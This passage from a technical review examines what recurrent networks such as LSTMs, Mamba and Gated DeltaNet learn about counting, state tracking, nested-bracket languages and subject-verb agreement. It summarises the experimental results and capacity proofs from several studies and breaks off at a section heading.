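| Gated DeltaNet | 99.3 / 82.0 | 80.5 / 32.2 | 71.7 / 26.8 | 1.4 / 0.3 | 34.0 / 32.8 |
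| Gated DeltaNet, extended | 99.3 / 98.3 | 58.2 / 23.3 | 77.6 / 31.7 | 100 / 47.2 | 46.8 / 45.2 |

The linear xLSTM extrapolates best on counting overall but fails at state tracking. The mixed version does both, but its state tracking comes from a nonlinear layer. That layer's gates depend on the previous hidden state, as in an LSTM, so it has to process symbols one at a time. The mixed version is also somewhat less accurate than the linear one on the longest counting strings, perhaps because only one of its two layers is linear.

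These scores are the best of five training runs, so they show what each design can reach rather than what it usually learns. The group includes developers of xLSTM, which is another reason for caution. The scores also cannot be plain yes-or-no accuracy, since guessing would get about half the parity answers right and several networks score around 1%. They are more useful for comparing the networks than as absolute figures.

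Even so, none of these experiments gives a reason to think that linear networks count better than LSTMs. Hartl and colleagues did not include an ordinary LSTM in their comparison. The best linear networks still make mistakes at 16 times their training length, while the LSTM that Gers and Schmidhuber trained on a^n b^n was correct at more than 30 times.

### How far they track state

The Mamba-3 experiments isolate the effect of rotation. Lahoti and colleagues trained on short sequences and tested on longer ones, with a scaled accuracy on which guessing scores about zero:

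| Network | Parity | Modular arithmetic | Modular arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3 | 100 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Mamba-3 without rotation | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet, extended | 100 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

A version of Mamba-3 whose rotations did not depend on the input also failed, scoring 1.6% on parity. These tasks measure only state tracking, so they do not show whether Mamba-3 counts further than Mamba-2. Mamba-3's rotations do not obviously help with an unbounded count.

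Rotation also does not help when the order of updates matters. Fujii and Yamakita (2026), in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3*, trained a one-block Mamba-3 on sequences of up to 64 updates. It scored 99.9% on sums modulo 5 but 0.8%, about chance level, on rearrangements of five objects. Using four blocks raised the score on rearrangements to 53%.

They then added a reflection to the update. The result of reflecting a point in one line and then another generally depends on the order, so reflections can represent swaps. With this change, one block scored 100% at length 64 and 99.6% at 128, though accuracy fell on longer sequences.

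Older recurrent networks remain hard to beat on these tasks. In *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) trained networks on sequences of length 1 to 40, tested them on lengths 41 to 500, and averaged the results over three runs. On parity, the simple recurrent network and the LSTM both scored 100%, while the ordinary Gated DeltaNet scored 53%, close to guessing. On a state-tracking task that involves following a position around a circle, the simple recurrent network scored 100% and the LSTM only 60%, although the LSTM is better at counting.

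### Does proven capacity predict what networks learn?

The experiments mostly agree with the proofs of what these networks cannot do. In multiple studies, Mamba, Mamba-2 and the ordinary Gated DeltaNet fail on parity when tested on sequences longer than those they were trained on. The designs that do better have negative or rotating multipliers.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports one exception, an ordinary Gated DeltaNet with 275 million parameters that was trained on 8 to 256 updates and stayed accurate on up to 64,000 updates such as x = x + 5. The rounding argument shows that some success of this kind is possible, but not that the trained network relies on rounding. The network was also far larger than those that failed on parity in the other studies.

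Proofs that a network can do something are a poorer guide to what it learns. Mamba can represent a counter for a^n b^n, but training did not produce one that worked much beyond 50 symbols. The extended Gated DeltaNet can in theory solve every finite-state problem, but its results on modular sums vary widely. It scored 99.3% on the related arithmetic task in the Mamba-3 paper, 84% at the training length in Fujii and Yamakita's experiments, and below 50% at every length in Hartl and colleagues' experiments. On swaps, the 275-million-parameter version was accurate up to roughly ten times its training length, after which its accuracy fell.

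One prediction based on the update formula also proved partly wrong. Hartl and colleagues expected Gated DeltaNet to count badly because it overwrites old values. It did count badly on a^n b^n c^n and majority, but its extended version scored highest of all the models on a^n b^n at length 2,048.

It is also unclear how much these abilities help a language model with ordinary tasks. Hartl and colleagues attribute xLSTM's good results on computer code to its combination of counting and state tracking. In one experiment, they replaced a transformer's attention layers with blocks that combine a linear recurrent layer and short-range attention, trained the resulting networks to imitate the original transformer, and tested them on programming problems. The linear xLSTM solved 76.8% on average, against 75.6% for the extended Gated DeltaNet. State tracking cannot explain that lead, because the linear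 xLSTM fails every state-tracking task in the same paper.

Ordinary language training also doesn't seem to bring out the full capacity. The benchmark paper tested Olmo-3-Hybrid, a seven-billion-parameter language model that combines attention with extended Gated DeltaNet layers. Without special training on the task, it did no better than chance on swaps, even in the shortest sequences.

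## Can recurrent networks handle nested brackets of several kinds?

Recognising Dyck-2, the language of balanced round and square brackets, requires a stack, not just counters. Small LSTMs that count well often fail at it, though how badly depends on their training, the depth of the nesting and the test task.

### The same strings with different answers

Suzgun and colleagues isolated the extra demand by training small networks, each with four hidden units, on two tasks with the same kind of input. They generated all the strings from a grammar for Dyck-2. In one task the correct predictions followed the rules of Dyck-2, and in the other they followed those of Shuffle-2, where each kind of bracket only has to balance separately. The table gives the median percentage of strings that each type of network got right over ten runs:

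| Network | Shuffle-2, 2–50 symbols | Shuffle-2, 52–100 symbols | Dyck-2, 2–50 symbols | Dyck-2, 52–100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 99.4 | 31.3 | 0.2 |
| GRU | 99.9 | 93.1 | 25.1 | 0.05 |
| Simple recurrent network | 55.4 | 2.8 | 12.2 | 0.01 |

On Dyck-2, the LSTMs' median accuracy was only 35.8% even on the training strings, so they had not learned the task. The best of the ten got 48% of the shorter test strings right and 1.5% of the longer ones.

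A single mistake fails the whole string, so a network that was right at 98% of steps, with errors spread at random, would get only about 36% of 50-symbol strings right. But Shuffle-2 used the same scoring, so the scoring does not explain the gap between the two tasks.

### Naming the closing bracket

Some other studies of Dyck-2 used an easier task. As Suzgun and colleagues describe it, Skachkova, Trost and Klakow (2018) removed the last symbol of each string and had the network supply it. Their GRUs and LSTMs were almost always right. Two tallies are enough for this task, because only one bracket is still open at that point. After ([][], for example, the round tally is 1 and the square tally is 0, so the missing bracket is round. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the task with a four-unit LSTM, the size that had failed on the harder Dyck-2 task, and it got every string right. Its cell state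 suggested that it was counting in a complicated way.

Jean-Philippe Bernardy (2018) and Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) tested whether the network could predict the kind of closing bracket, given that the next symbol was a closing bracket. Counting the open brackets of each kind is not always enough to do this. After ([ and after [( both counts are 1, but the next closing bracket must be square in the first case and round in the second. The task is still easier than full prediction, since the network does not have to predict whether a bracket can close or whether the string can end.

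Many closing brackets can also be predicted with very little memory. A closing bracket that comes directly after an opening one must match it. If all strings of a given length are equally likely, this applies to about half of the closing brackets in long strings. With two kinds of bracket, a network that remembered only the last symbol and guessed in the other cases would therefore be right about 75% of the time.

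Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, judged that no earlier study had got ordinary recurrent networks to perform well on Dyck-2. Bernardy did better with a purpose-built network whose units had stack-like states, which handled longer and more deeply nested strings.

### Is the difficulty length or depth?

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, used the same strict scoring as Suzgun and colleagues and obtained much higher scores. They also separated a string's length from its depth, which is the largest number of brackets open at once. Longer random strings tend to be deeper, so a test on longer strings is usually also a test on deeper ones.

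In the table, the first two columns of scores are for LSTMs trained on strings of any depth. The last two are for LSTMs whose training and test strings were nested at most ten levels deep. All the training strings had at most 50 symbols.

| Language | 2–50 symbols, any depth | 52–100 symbols, any depth | 52–100 symbols, depth up to 10 | 102–150 symbols, depth up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | 99.5% | 75.1% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
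| Dyck-3 | 97.3% | 54.0% | 96.3% | 89.5% |
| Dyck-4 | 97.8% | 50.7% | 95.1% | 87.0% |

Bhattamishra and colleagues think they did better at the training lengths because they tuned their networks more thoroughly. They tried about 56 settings for each dataset, with up to 256 hidden units and 100 passes through the data, and averaged the five best. They also report that LSTMs with eight units could learn Dyck-2 at the training lengths. The earlier failure at those lengths therefore seems to come largely from how the networks were set up and trained.

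Depth accounts for most of the remaining difficulty. When depth stayed within ten, doubling the length hardly affected the score on Dyck-2. In another experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues kept the length between 2 and 100 symbols, trained networks on depths up to 15 and tested them on deeper strings. Accuracy fell gradually as depth increased. Length also has some effect, since the scores on Dyck-3 and Dyck-4 fell below 90% at 102 to 150 symbols even with the depth limit.

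Changing the statistics of the strings mattered less. When Bhattamishra and colleagues altered the probabilities in the grammar but kept the same range of lengths as in training, the LSTMs still got about 99% of the Dyck-2 strings and at least 94.9% of the Dyck-4 strings right.

The researchers also looked for a stack inside the LSTM. A small classifier could read the current depth from the cell state with perfect accuracy. Other classifiers could recover the individual open brackets from the hidden state, including on strings longer than those in training. However, the researchers trained these classifiers together with the LSTM, which may have led it to store the brackets in a readable form. The classifiers' success is therefore weaker evidence that ordinary training produces a stack.

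### Building a stack inside the hidden state

A recurrent network can store the open brackets exactly if the nesting depth is limited. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) proved this in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* for the Dyck-(k,m) languages, which have k kinds of bracket and at most m open at once. A finite-state machine can handle any of these languages because only a finite number of stacks of open brackets can occur. With two kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of three, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, including the empty one.

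Giving a network a separate unit for every possible stack soon becomes impractical. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of 100,000 kinds of bracket, about the size of a vocabulary, nested to depth three. A standard construction of that sort would need around 10²⁰ units, while their LSTM needs 150.

For two kinds and depth three, their LSTM needs six units, which form three slots of two units each. A slot holds (1, 0) for a round bracket, (0, 1) for a square one and (0, 0) when it is empty. The first slot is the bottom of the stack. On ([()]) the cell changes as follows:

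| Symbol read | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | round | empty | empty | ( or [ or ) |
| [ | round | square | empty | ( or [ or ] |
| ( | round | square | round | ) |
| ) | round | square | empty | ( or [ or ] |
| ] | round | empty | empty | ( or [ or ) |
| ) | empty | empty | empty | ( or [ or end of string |

The gates do all the work:

- When the network reads an opening bracket, it proposes that bracket's code for all three slots, but the input gate is open only at the first free one. The forget gate is 1 everywhere, so the older brackets stay in place.
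- When it reads a closing bracket, the forget gate drops to 0 at the top occupied slot and erases it. The input gate stays shut.
- The output gate hides every slot below the top one. The hidden state therefore contains only the most recent open bracket, in its own slot, and at the next step the gates use that position to find where to write or erase.

The output layer can read all the permitted next symbols from this hidden state. If the visible bracket is round, a closing round bracket may come next. An opening bracket may come next unless the third slot is full, and the string may end if the hidden state is all zeros.

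A simple recurrent network has no gates, so it needs twelve units for the same task, enough for two copies of the stack. At each step, the network shifts every item down in one copy to make room for a new bracket, and up in the other to remove the top one. The current symbol adds a large negative number to whichever copy is wrong for that symbol, and the squashing function turns that copy into zeros, so the network works from the other.

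When there are many kinds of bracket, Hewitt and colleagues save units by giving each kind a binary code of about log₂ k digits instead of its own unit. If the output layer only added up the units that should be on, the code 01 would also match 11, so each slot also stores the opposite of every digit and a few constant units. This comes to 3⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 units per slot, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For 128 kinds, a slot takes 20 units instead of 128. The LSTM needs m slots and the simple recurrent network needs 2m.

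No other design can use far fewer units. The network must distinguish k^m different full stacks, which takes m log₂ k bits. If each unit holds a fixed number of bits, the number of units must grow at least in proportion to m log k, as it does in this construction.

The drawback is that the six-unit network cannot store a fourth open bracket. Each extra level of nesting needs two more units with their own weights, whereas the hand-built counter for a^n b^n described earlier uses the same weights for every count that the computer can store. Hewitt and colleagues defend the limit on depth by noting that nesting in natural language rarely goes deeper than three levels.

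By the same formula, the four-unit networks of Suzgun and colleagues have slots for only two open brackets, while a 50-symbol string can be nested 25 deep. A unit can hold more than one bracket if it uses values between 0 and 1, as the eight-unit LSTMs of Bhattamishra and colleagues probably did. But such values are more sensitive to small errors than saturated ones, which may partly explain why accuracy falls with depth.

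### What trained LSTMs do with bounded depth

Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the size given by their formula, from 6 to 100 units, on 2 to 128 kinds of bracket nested to depth three or five. The test strings were up to twice as long as the longest training strings but nested no more deeply.

After training on 20 million symbols, the LSTMs predicted the right kind of closing bracket with an error rate below one in 10,000. A prediction counted as correct if the network gave the right kind more than 80% of the total probability it gave to closing brackets. Hewitt and colleagues averaged the results across distances between the opening and closing bracket, so that the many short pairs did not dominate the score.

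With 128 kinds of bracket, only 31% of the stacks in the test strings had occurred in training. The LSTMs cannot have handled the others by looking up a memorised state for each whole stack. Storing each bracket separately would explain the result, because the networks could then represent new combinations of familiar brackets. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs use stack-like operations, but did not examine the trained networks for them.

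Hewitt and colleagues' test is narrower than the one Suzgun and colleagues used, since it scores only the choice among closing brackets. It leaves out the other decisions, such as whether the string can end, because counting is enough to make them.

### Giving the network a separate stack

The alternative is to attach a stack to the network and let it learn when to use it. An ordinary stack either adds or removes an item, and gradient descent cannot adjust an all-or-nothing choice gradually. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, replaced the choice with two weights, push and pop, which add up to 1:

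new top = push · v + pop · s₁

new item i = push · sᵢ₋₁ + pop · sᵢ₊₁

Here v is the value the network is storing, s₀ is the old top item and s₁ is the one below it. When push is 1, every item moves down and v goes on top. When pop is 1, every item moves up. At values between 0 and 1, the stack holds a mixture. If s₁ is 0.3, v is 1, push is 0.9 and pop is 0.1, the new top is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. A slight change in push changes the stack only slightly, so gradient descent can train the network.

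These mixtures introduce small errors that build up over long sequences. Joulin and Mikolov reduced them by rounding the weights to a definite action at test time. On the language a^n b^m c^(n+m), this raised the share of lengths their stack network got right from 43% to 100%.

The study did not test Dyck languages, but one of its tasks also depends on order. The network reads a string made up of two different symbols and then has to produce it backwards. The networks were trained on strings of fewer than 20 symbols and tested on strings of up to 60. The stack network learned to reverse the longer strings, while the simple recurrent network and the LSTM did not. Training was unreliable, so it was restarted from several random starting points.

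Suzgun and colleagues reported the first networks with added memory to learn Dyck-2. Their version combines the top item on the stack with the previous hidden state before each update. They trained a network with eight hidden units and one number per stack item on 5,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, the median score was 100% and the worst of ten runs got 99.96%. Plain LSTMs of the same size had a median of 1%, though they trained for only three passes through the data. Joulin and Mikolov's design also had a median of 100%, but its runs ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 70%.

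Training was less reliable with more kinds of bracket. On Dyck-3, the new design was perfect in eight of ten runs and averaged 80%. On Dyck-6, none of the networks with added memory scored above about 60% until Suzgun and colleagues gave them twelve hidden units and five numbers per stored item. The worst run of their stack network then reached 99.3%. If each item is stored as a single number, the six kinds of bracket have to be six different values of that number, and using five numbers leaves more room between the kinds.

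### Matching the memory to the task

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, made a much broader comparison, training 20,910 models on 15 tasks. Besides ordinary networks, they tested Joulin and Mikolov's stack network and a network with a tape, a row of memory cells that it can move along in either direction. The training sequences had up to 40 symbols and the test sequences 41 to 500. The scores below are the percentage of output symbols that each type of network got right, taken from the best of ten random starts:

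| Task | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Stack network | Tape network | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Carry out a list of stack operations | 56.0 | 59.1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Modular arithmetic with brackets | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 20 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 50 |
| Sort symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 20 |

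A stack suits the first task but not the fourth, where symbols have to come out in the order they were stored. Sorting needs only a count of each symbol, and the LSTM did better on it than both networks with extra memory. None of the 15 tasks is a Dyck language, but the arithmetic task has nested brackets, and its results follow the same pattern as those on Dyck-2.

Delétang and colleagues also examined how the stack network did the arithmetic. It stored the result so far when a bracket opened, left the stack unchanged while it read numbers and operators, and retrieved the stored result when the bracket closed. This is better evidence of a general method than its score is, although small errors can still add up on longer inputs.

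### Separating length, depth and statistics

Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, tried to extend the range of a recurrent network without adding a stack. Their network applies the same update five times per symbol and never resets its state. They trained it on 10,000 strings of at most 40 symbols from Dyck-(30,5), which has 30 kinds of bracket nested up to five deep. After each symbol, the network had to name the bracket that would close the most recent open one, or indicate that none was open.

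The main test changed both the length and the statistics of the strings. Each string started with a random series of opening brackets and then repeated one short pair, as in [()()(). After each opening round bracket, the answer is the matching closing bracket, but after each closing round bracket, the network has to have retained the square bracket from the start. The network was right at about 80% of positions on strings of up to 100,000 symbols.

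The baseline for that figure is about 50%, which a network scores if it has lost the first brackets and retains only the repeating pair. If it gets all the easy positions right, an overall accuracy of 80% means it gets about 60% of the positions that need long memory right. Ordinary LSTMs, Mamba-2 and transformers lost accuracy soon after the training length. A fine-tuned language model with four billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, was down to about 50% at 20,480 symbols.

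The comparison does not show that LSTMs cannot learn the language. The training set had at most 400,000 symbols, whereas Hewitt and colleagues needed 20 million for their best results. An LSTM with an extra feed-forward layer also did well when Takashiro and colleagues used it for the repeated update. They chose each model's learning rate by its accuracy on random strings of 1,280 to 2,560 symbols, so long strings affected the choice of model even though none were in the training data.

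To test depth, Takashiro and colleagues kept the strings short and raised the maximum depth from five to ten. They froze the network and trained new classifiers to read the open brackets from its hidden state. These classifiers recovered the brackets more accurately than similar ones did for the ordinary networks. The hidden state therefore carries some information about stacks deeper than those in the network's training data, but the researchers did not report whether the network's own predictions were correct at those depths.

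## Do networks trained on text make verbs agree with the right noun?

A relative clause can put a second subject and verb between a noun and its own verb, much as one pair of brackets can enclose another. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the verb "feed" has to match "boys", although the singular words "Mary" and "chases" separate them. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained a simple recurrent network with 70 hidden units on a small artificial language that included sentences like this.

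The language had 23 symbols, including "who" and a full stop. Elman gave each one an arbitrary code, so the code for "boy" was no more like the code for "boys" than the code for "sees". The network's only task was to predict the next word, and it had to learn from word order alone which words were nouns, which nouns were plural and which verbs went with them.

In pilot runs, the network did not learn when complex sentences were present from the start. Elman therefore trained it on four successive sets of 10,000 sentences, in which the share with relative clauses rose from zero to 25%, 50% and 75%. On new sentences from the same grammar, the network's predictions were fairly close to the true probabilities. After "boys who Mary chases", it predicted a plural verb to agree with "boys" rather than another noun, since "boys" was already the object of "chases".

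Elman also compared the network's hidden states on "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Along one direction in the state space, the hidden states for the two sentences differed throughout the relative clause, which is the same in both, and converged at the main verb, after which the number of the subject no longer matters. The network's record of how deeply a clause was embedded degraded after about three levels.

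This was early evidence that a network could retain a subject's number across another subject and verb. But the test used the same few words as the training data, and Elman showed predictions for representative sentences without reporting accuracy for each construction. Real text has thousands of words, and its sentences are much less regular.

### Agreement in sentences from Wikipedia

Linzen and colleagues took about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences of under 50 words, each with at least one present-tense verb. If a sentence had several, they picked one at random. The right answer was whether that verb was singular or plural, so they could make training examples without identifying the subject. They used an automatic parser only to sort the test sentences by difficulty.

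Because the hard constructions are rare, 90% of the sentences went into the test and only 9% into training. The vocabulary contained the 10,000 most common words, and a part-of-speech tag replaced each rarer word. The tags marked nouns as singular or plural, which made the task a little easier. They replaced about 7% of the subjects.

They trained LSTMs with 50 hidden units on four different tasks:

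| Training task | What the network reads | What it has to give | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The keys to the cabinet | singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | the same words and the verb's singular form | singular or plural | 0.80% |
| Grammaticality | a whole sentence, with the wrong verb form in half the cases | grammatical or not | 2.5% |
| Next-word prediction | The keys to the cabinet | a probability for every word | 6.78% |

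The first three tasks use labels that direct the network towards agreement. The fourth is ordinary language modelling, and the network passes if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is" when the subject is plural. Knowing the verb helped slightly in the second task, perhaps because its meaning can identify the subject. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", for example, the subject is probably "people" because a capital is unlikely to eat.

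### Why an error rate below 1% says little

Attractors are rare in ordinary text. Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018), in *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, counted the test sentences:

| Attractors | Test sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,146,330 | 94.7% |
| 1 | 52,599 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 9,380 | 0.77% |
| 3 | 2,051 | 0.17% |
| 4 | 561 | 0.05% |
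| 5 | 159 | 0.01% |

A network that failed on every sentence with two or more attractors and got all the others right would have an overall error rate of only 1.0%. One that failed on every sentence with any attractor would have an error rate of 5.3%, still lower than the 6.78% of the network trained on next-word prediction.

The number-prediction network did much better than that on the hard sentences. Its error was 4.1% with one attractor and rose gradually to 17.6% with four. When no nouns came between the subject and the verb, the error hardly changed as the distance between them grew to 15 words.

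As a control, Linzen and colleagues trained another LSTM on only the nouns of each sentence, in their original order. Its overall error was 4.2%, so the nouns alone were enough to predict whether the verb was singular or plural in about 95% of cases. But its error reached 84% when there were four attractors. The network trained on full sentences must therefore have used other words to find the subject.

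In sentences where the only noun between the subject and the verb was an attractor (a noun that differs from the subject in number), the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause and 9.9% with a clause that began with a word like "that". It rose to 25% when the clause had no such word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". That is only slightly better than always answering "singular", which would give an error rate of about 32% over the whole corpus. The network also chose a plural verb instead of "has" in "The ship that the player drives has", possibly because it treated "drives" as a plural noun.

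On the hardest sentences, the network trained on next-word prediction did worse than chance. Its 50 units might have been too few to predict words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, so Linzen and colleagues also tested a Google language model with 1.04 billion parameters. With one attractor, its error rate was 28.5%, against 32.6% for their own small model on the same sentences. With four attractors, the large model did worse than always guessing "singular". They concluded that an LSTM needs more direct training than next-word prediction to learn this kind of dependency.

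### Next-word prediction reconsidered

Kuncoro and colleagues soon contradicted that conclusion. They trained LSTMs on next-word prediction with the same data and found that larger networks made fewer agreement errors. An LSTM with 350 units had an error rate of 14.1% on sentences with four attractors, lower than the 2016 network trained directly on number prediction. Going from 50 to 150 units improved perplexity by only about 10%, so networks that differ little in average word prediction can differ much more on hard sentences.

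Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the Google model was far larger and still did badly. Kuncoro and colleagues say the type of text and the training settings matter too. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) also found that a carefully tuned language model came close to the directly trained network on these sentences.

But the sentences with several attractors are a flawed test, because the subject is the first noun in about 80% of them, as Kuncoro and colleagues point out. More attractors make it harder to succeed by agreeing with the nearest noun, but a network that always agreed with the first noun would still be right at least 80% of the time on such sentences. That is not far below the 86% that the 350-unit LSTM achieved with four attractors. In a control experiment that broke the link between the first noun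 and the subject, Kuncoro and colleagues found that the LSTM had relied on the first noun to some extent.

### Does it help to build in the structure?

Kuncoro and colleagues also tested recurrent neural network grammars (RNNGs), which build a tree of phrases as they produce a sentence. When an RNNG reaches the end of a phrase such as "the flowers in the vase", it replaces the parts with a single list of numbers that represents the whole phrase. When it reaches the verb, its most recent item therefore represents the complete subject, whereas an LSTM's most recent input is the word "vase".

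They compared three orders of building the tree. A top-down network opens each phrase before its words, a bottom-up one forms it after them, and a left-corner one does so after the first part. The errors were:

| Network | 2 attractors | 3 attractors | 4 attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 350 units | 5.8% | 9.6% | 14.1% |
| RNNG, top-down | 5.5% | 7.8% | 8.9% |
| RNNG, left-corner | 5.4% | 8.2% | 9.9% |
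| RNNG, bottom-up | 5.7% | 8.5% | 9.7% |

The networks differed little with two attractors. With four, the top-down network made about 50 errors on the 561 sentences and the LSTM made about 79. Kuncoro and colleagues report that the top-down order was significantly better than the others with four attractors, although its lead over bottom-up was only about five sentences.

An RNNG learns from sentences that a parser has already divided into phrases, so it gets information that an ordinary LSTM doesn't. To separate the effect of this information from that of the RNNG's design, the researchers trained an LSTM that read the phrase brackets as extra symbols in the sequence. This hardly improved agreement. The RNNG's gain therefore came from combining the words of a phrase into one unit, not from the brackets alone. Better word prediction doesn't explain the gain either, because the plain LSTM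 had the lowest perplexity, at 72.6 against 77.9 for the RNNG.

The question is still open for larger models. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) tests networks with built-in syntax on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model that produces trees gives a separate probability to each possible tree for a sentence, so the study adds up the probabilities of up to 300 candidate trees, whereas Kuncoro and colleagues used only the best one they found.

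### Taking away the meaning

In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network can get the verb right because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava and colleagues removed such cues by replacing every content word with a random one of the same part of speech and grammatical form. Words such as "it", "the" and "for" stayed in place. For example:

- Original: It presents the case for marriage equality and states
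- Random words: It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds

The network passes on the second sentence if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find". The meanings of "shuttle" and "insurance" don't help it choose the verb, and this combination of words is very unlikely to have appeared in its training text.

They made nine random versions of each sentence in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. At least three words stood between the two that had to agree. The LSTMs had learned next-word prediction from 90 million words of Wikipedia in each language. For comparison, Gulordava and colleagues also trained an LSTM that could use only a window of five words. The table gives the percentage correct:

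| Language | Number of original sentences | LSTM, original words | LSTM, random words | Five-word LSTM, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 |

Accuracy fell by about 7 points in three of the languages and by 14 in Hebrew, but stayed well above chance, so meaning and familiar word combinations cannot account for most of the LSTMs' success. In Italian, native speakers' accuracy also fell by about 6 points on the same sentences, so part of the drop may come from how odd the sentences are.

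But the English average is misleading, because it combines two constructions whose accuracy changed in opposite directions. When a clause separated the subject from its verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7%. When a word like "and" joined two verbs, as in the example above, it rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Some of the original sentences were ambiguous, such as "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" would also be possible as a noun, and the random replacements tended to remove this ambiguity. On ordinary subject–verb agreement, English lost about 21 points, Hebrew lost a similar amount, and Italian lost less than a point.

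The random words also leave some shortcuts in place. The five-word LSTM came within about 3 points of the full one in Hebrew and Russian, where many of the words that had to agree were close enough together to fit in its window. In other cases, a network can use a nearer word instead of the noun. In the Italian phrase "un film inutile ma almeno festivo e giovanile" ("a useless but at least festive and youthful film"), all three adjectives must be singular, so a network can match the last one to the second. On this construction, the LSTM scored 98% even with random words.

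### Choosing the sentences by construction

*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) uses templates to generate about 350,000 sentence pairs. In most pairs, the sentences differ in only one word, such as "The author laughs" and "The author laugh", and a language model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. With templates, a test can include rare constructions in equal numbers and every combination of singular and plural nouns.

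They used an LSTM with the same settings as those of Gulordava and colleagues, and a second one that also learned to give each word a detailed grammatical tag. Guessing would give 50%:

| Construction | Example | LSTM | LSTM with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The author **laughs** | 94% | 100% |
| Clause after a verb | The bankers knew the officer **smiles** | 99% | 93% |
| Two distant verbs | The manager writes in a journal every day and **likes** to watch television shows | 61% | 81% |
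| Across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 57% | 69% |
| Across a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater **smile** | 56% | 74% |
| Across an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love **swims** | 50% | 57% |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 84% | 89% |

The 99% in the second row shows that the network does not always make the verb agree with the first noun. The low scores for verbs separated from their subjects by a phrase or clause are harder to reconcile with the Wikipedia results. Marvin and Linzen think their sentences are more difficult than those Gulordava and colleagues could find in a small corpus.

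Attractors explain only part of the failure. For verbs across an object relative clause, the LSTM's accuracy depended on both nouns:

- 83% when both were singular
- 51% with a singular subject and a plural noun in the clause
- 18% with a plural subject and a singular noun in the clause, as in "The authors that the minister likes laugh"
- 50% when both were plural

A network that agreed with the nearest noun half the time and chose the singular the other half would score 100%, 50%, 0% and 50%. The actual results are close to these scores, so an average of 50% can come from systematic errors as well as from random guessing.

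The scoring method may also have lowered these figures. Marvin and Linzen compare the probabilities of whole sentences, so the words after the verb also affect the result. They note that at the verb, the LSTM typically gave the grammatical form the higher probability, even in sentences with object relative clauses.

### Common verbs and rare ones

Even in the simple sentences, the LSTM's accuracy depended on the verb. It was 100% for "is" and "are" but 60% for "swims". Marvin and Linzen suggest that the network may have learned less well whether rare verbs are singular or plural, or that its predictions are less reliable for words with low probabilities. Either way, they argue, a fully abstract rule would not depend on the verb.

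Pannitto and Herbelot (2022), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Validate Usage-Based Theories of Grammar Acquisition?*, interpret the same result differently. In usage-based theories, people learn grammar from experience with particular words, so a learner can master agreement for some verbs before others. On that view, one would expect this variation from a learner with partial competence.

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, separate two questions that these tests tend to mix: whether a model can choose the right form of any verb in a given sentence, and whether it would usually produce a correct form if it chose the verb itself. They measured each separately and found that the standard tests overestimate how systematic models are. Models scored up to 40% better on verbs to which they gave a high probability in the context,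 so a model can write mostly correct sentences and still have trouble with an unexpected verb.

Tests can reveal such an effect of frequency, but finding its cause requires changing the training data. *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) does this with small transformers. It varies how strongly each verb is associated with a few nouns, and leaves some subject-verb pairs out of the training data. The experiment uses new sets of 12,000 sentences and ten training runs for each setting, so it can separate the effect of varied pairings from that of a particular set of words or starting weights.

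### LSTMs and attention-only networks

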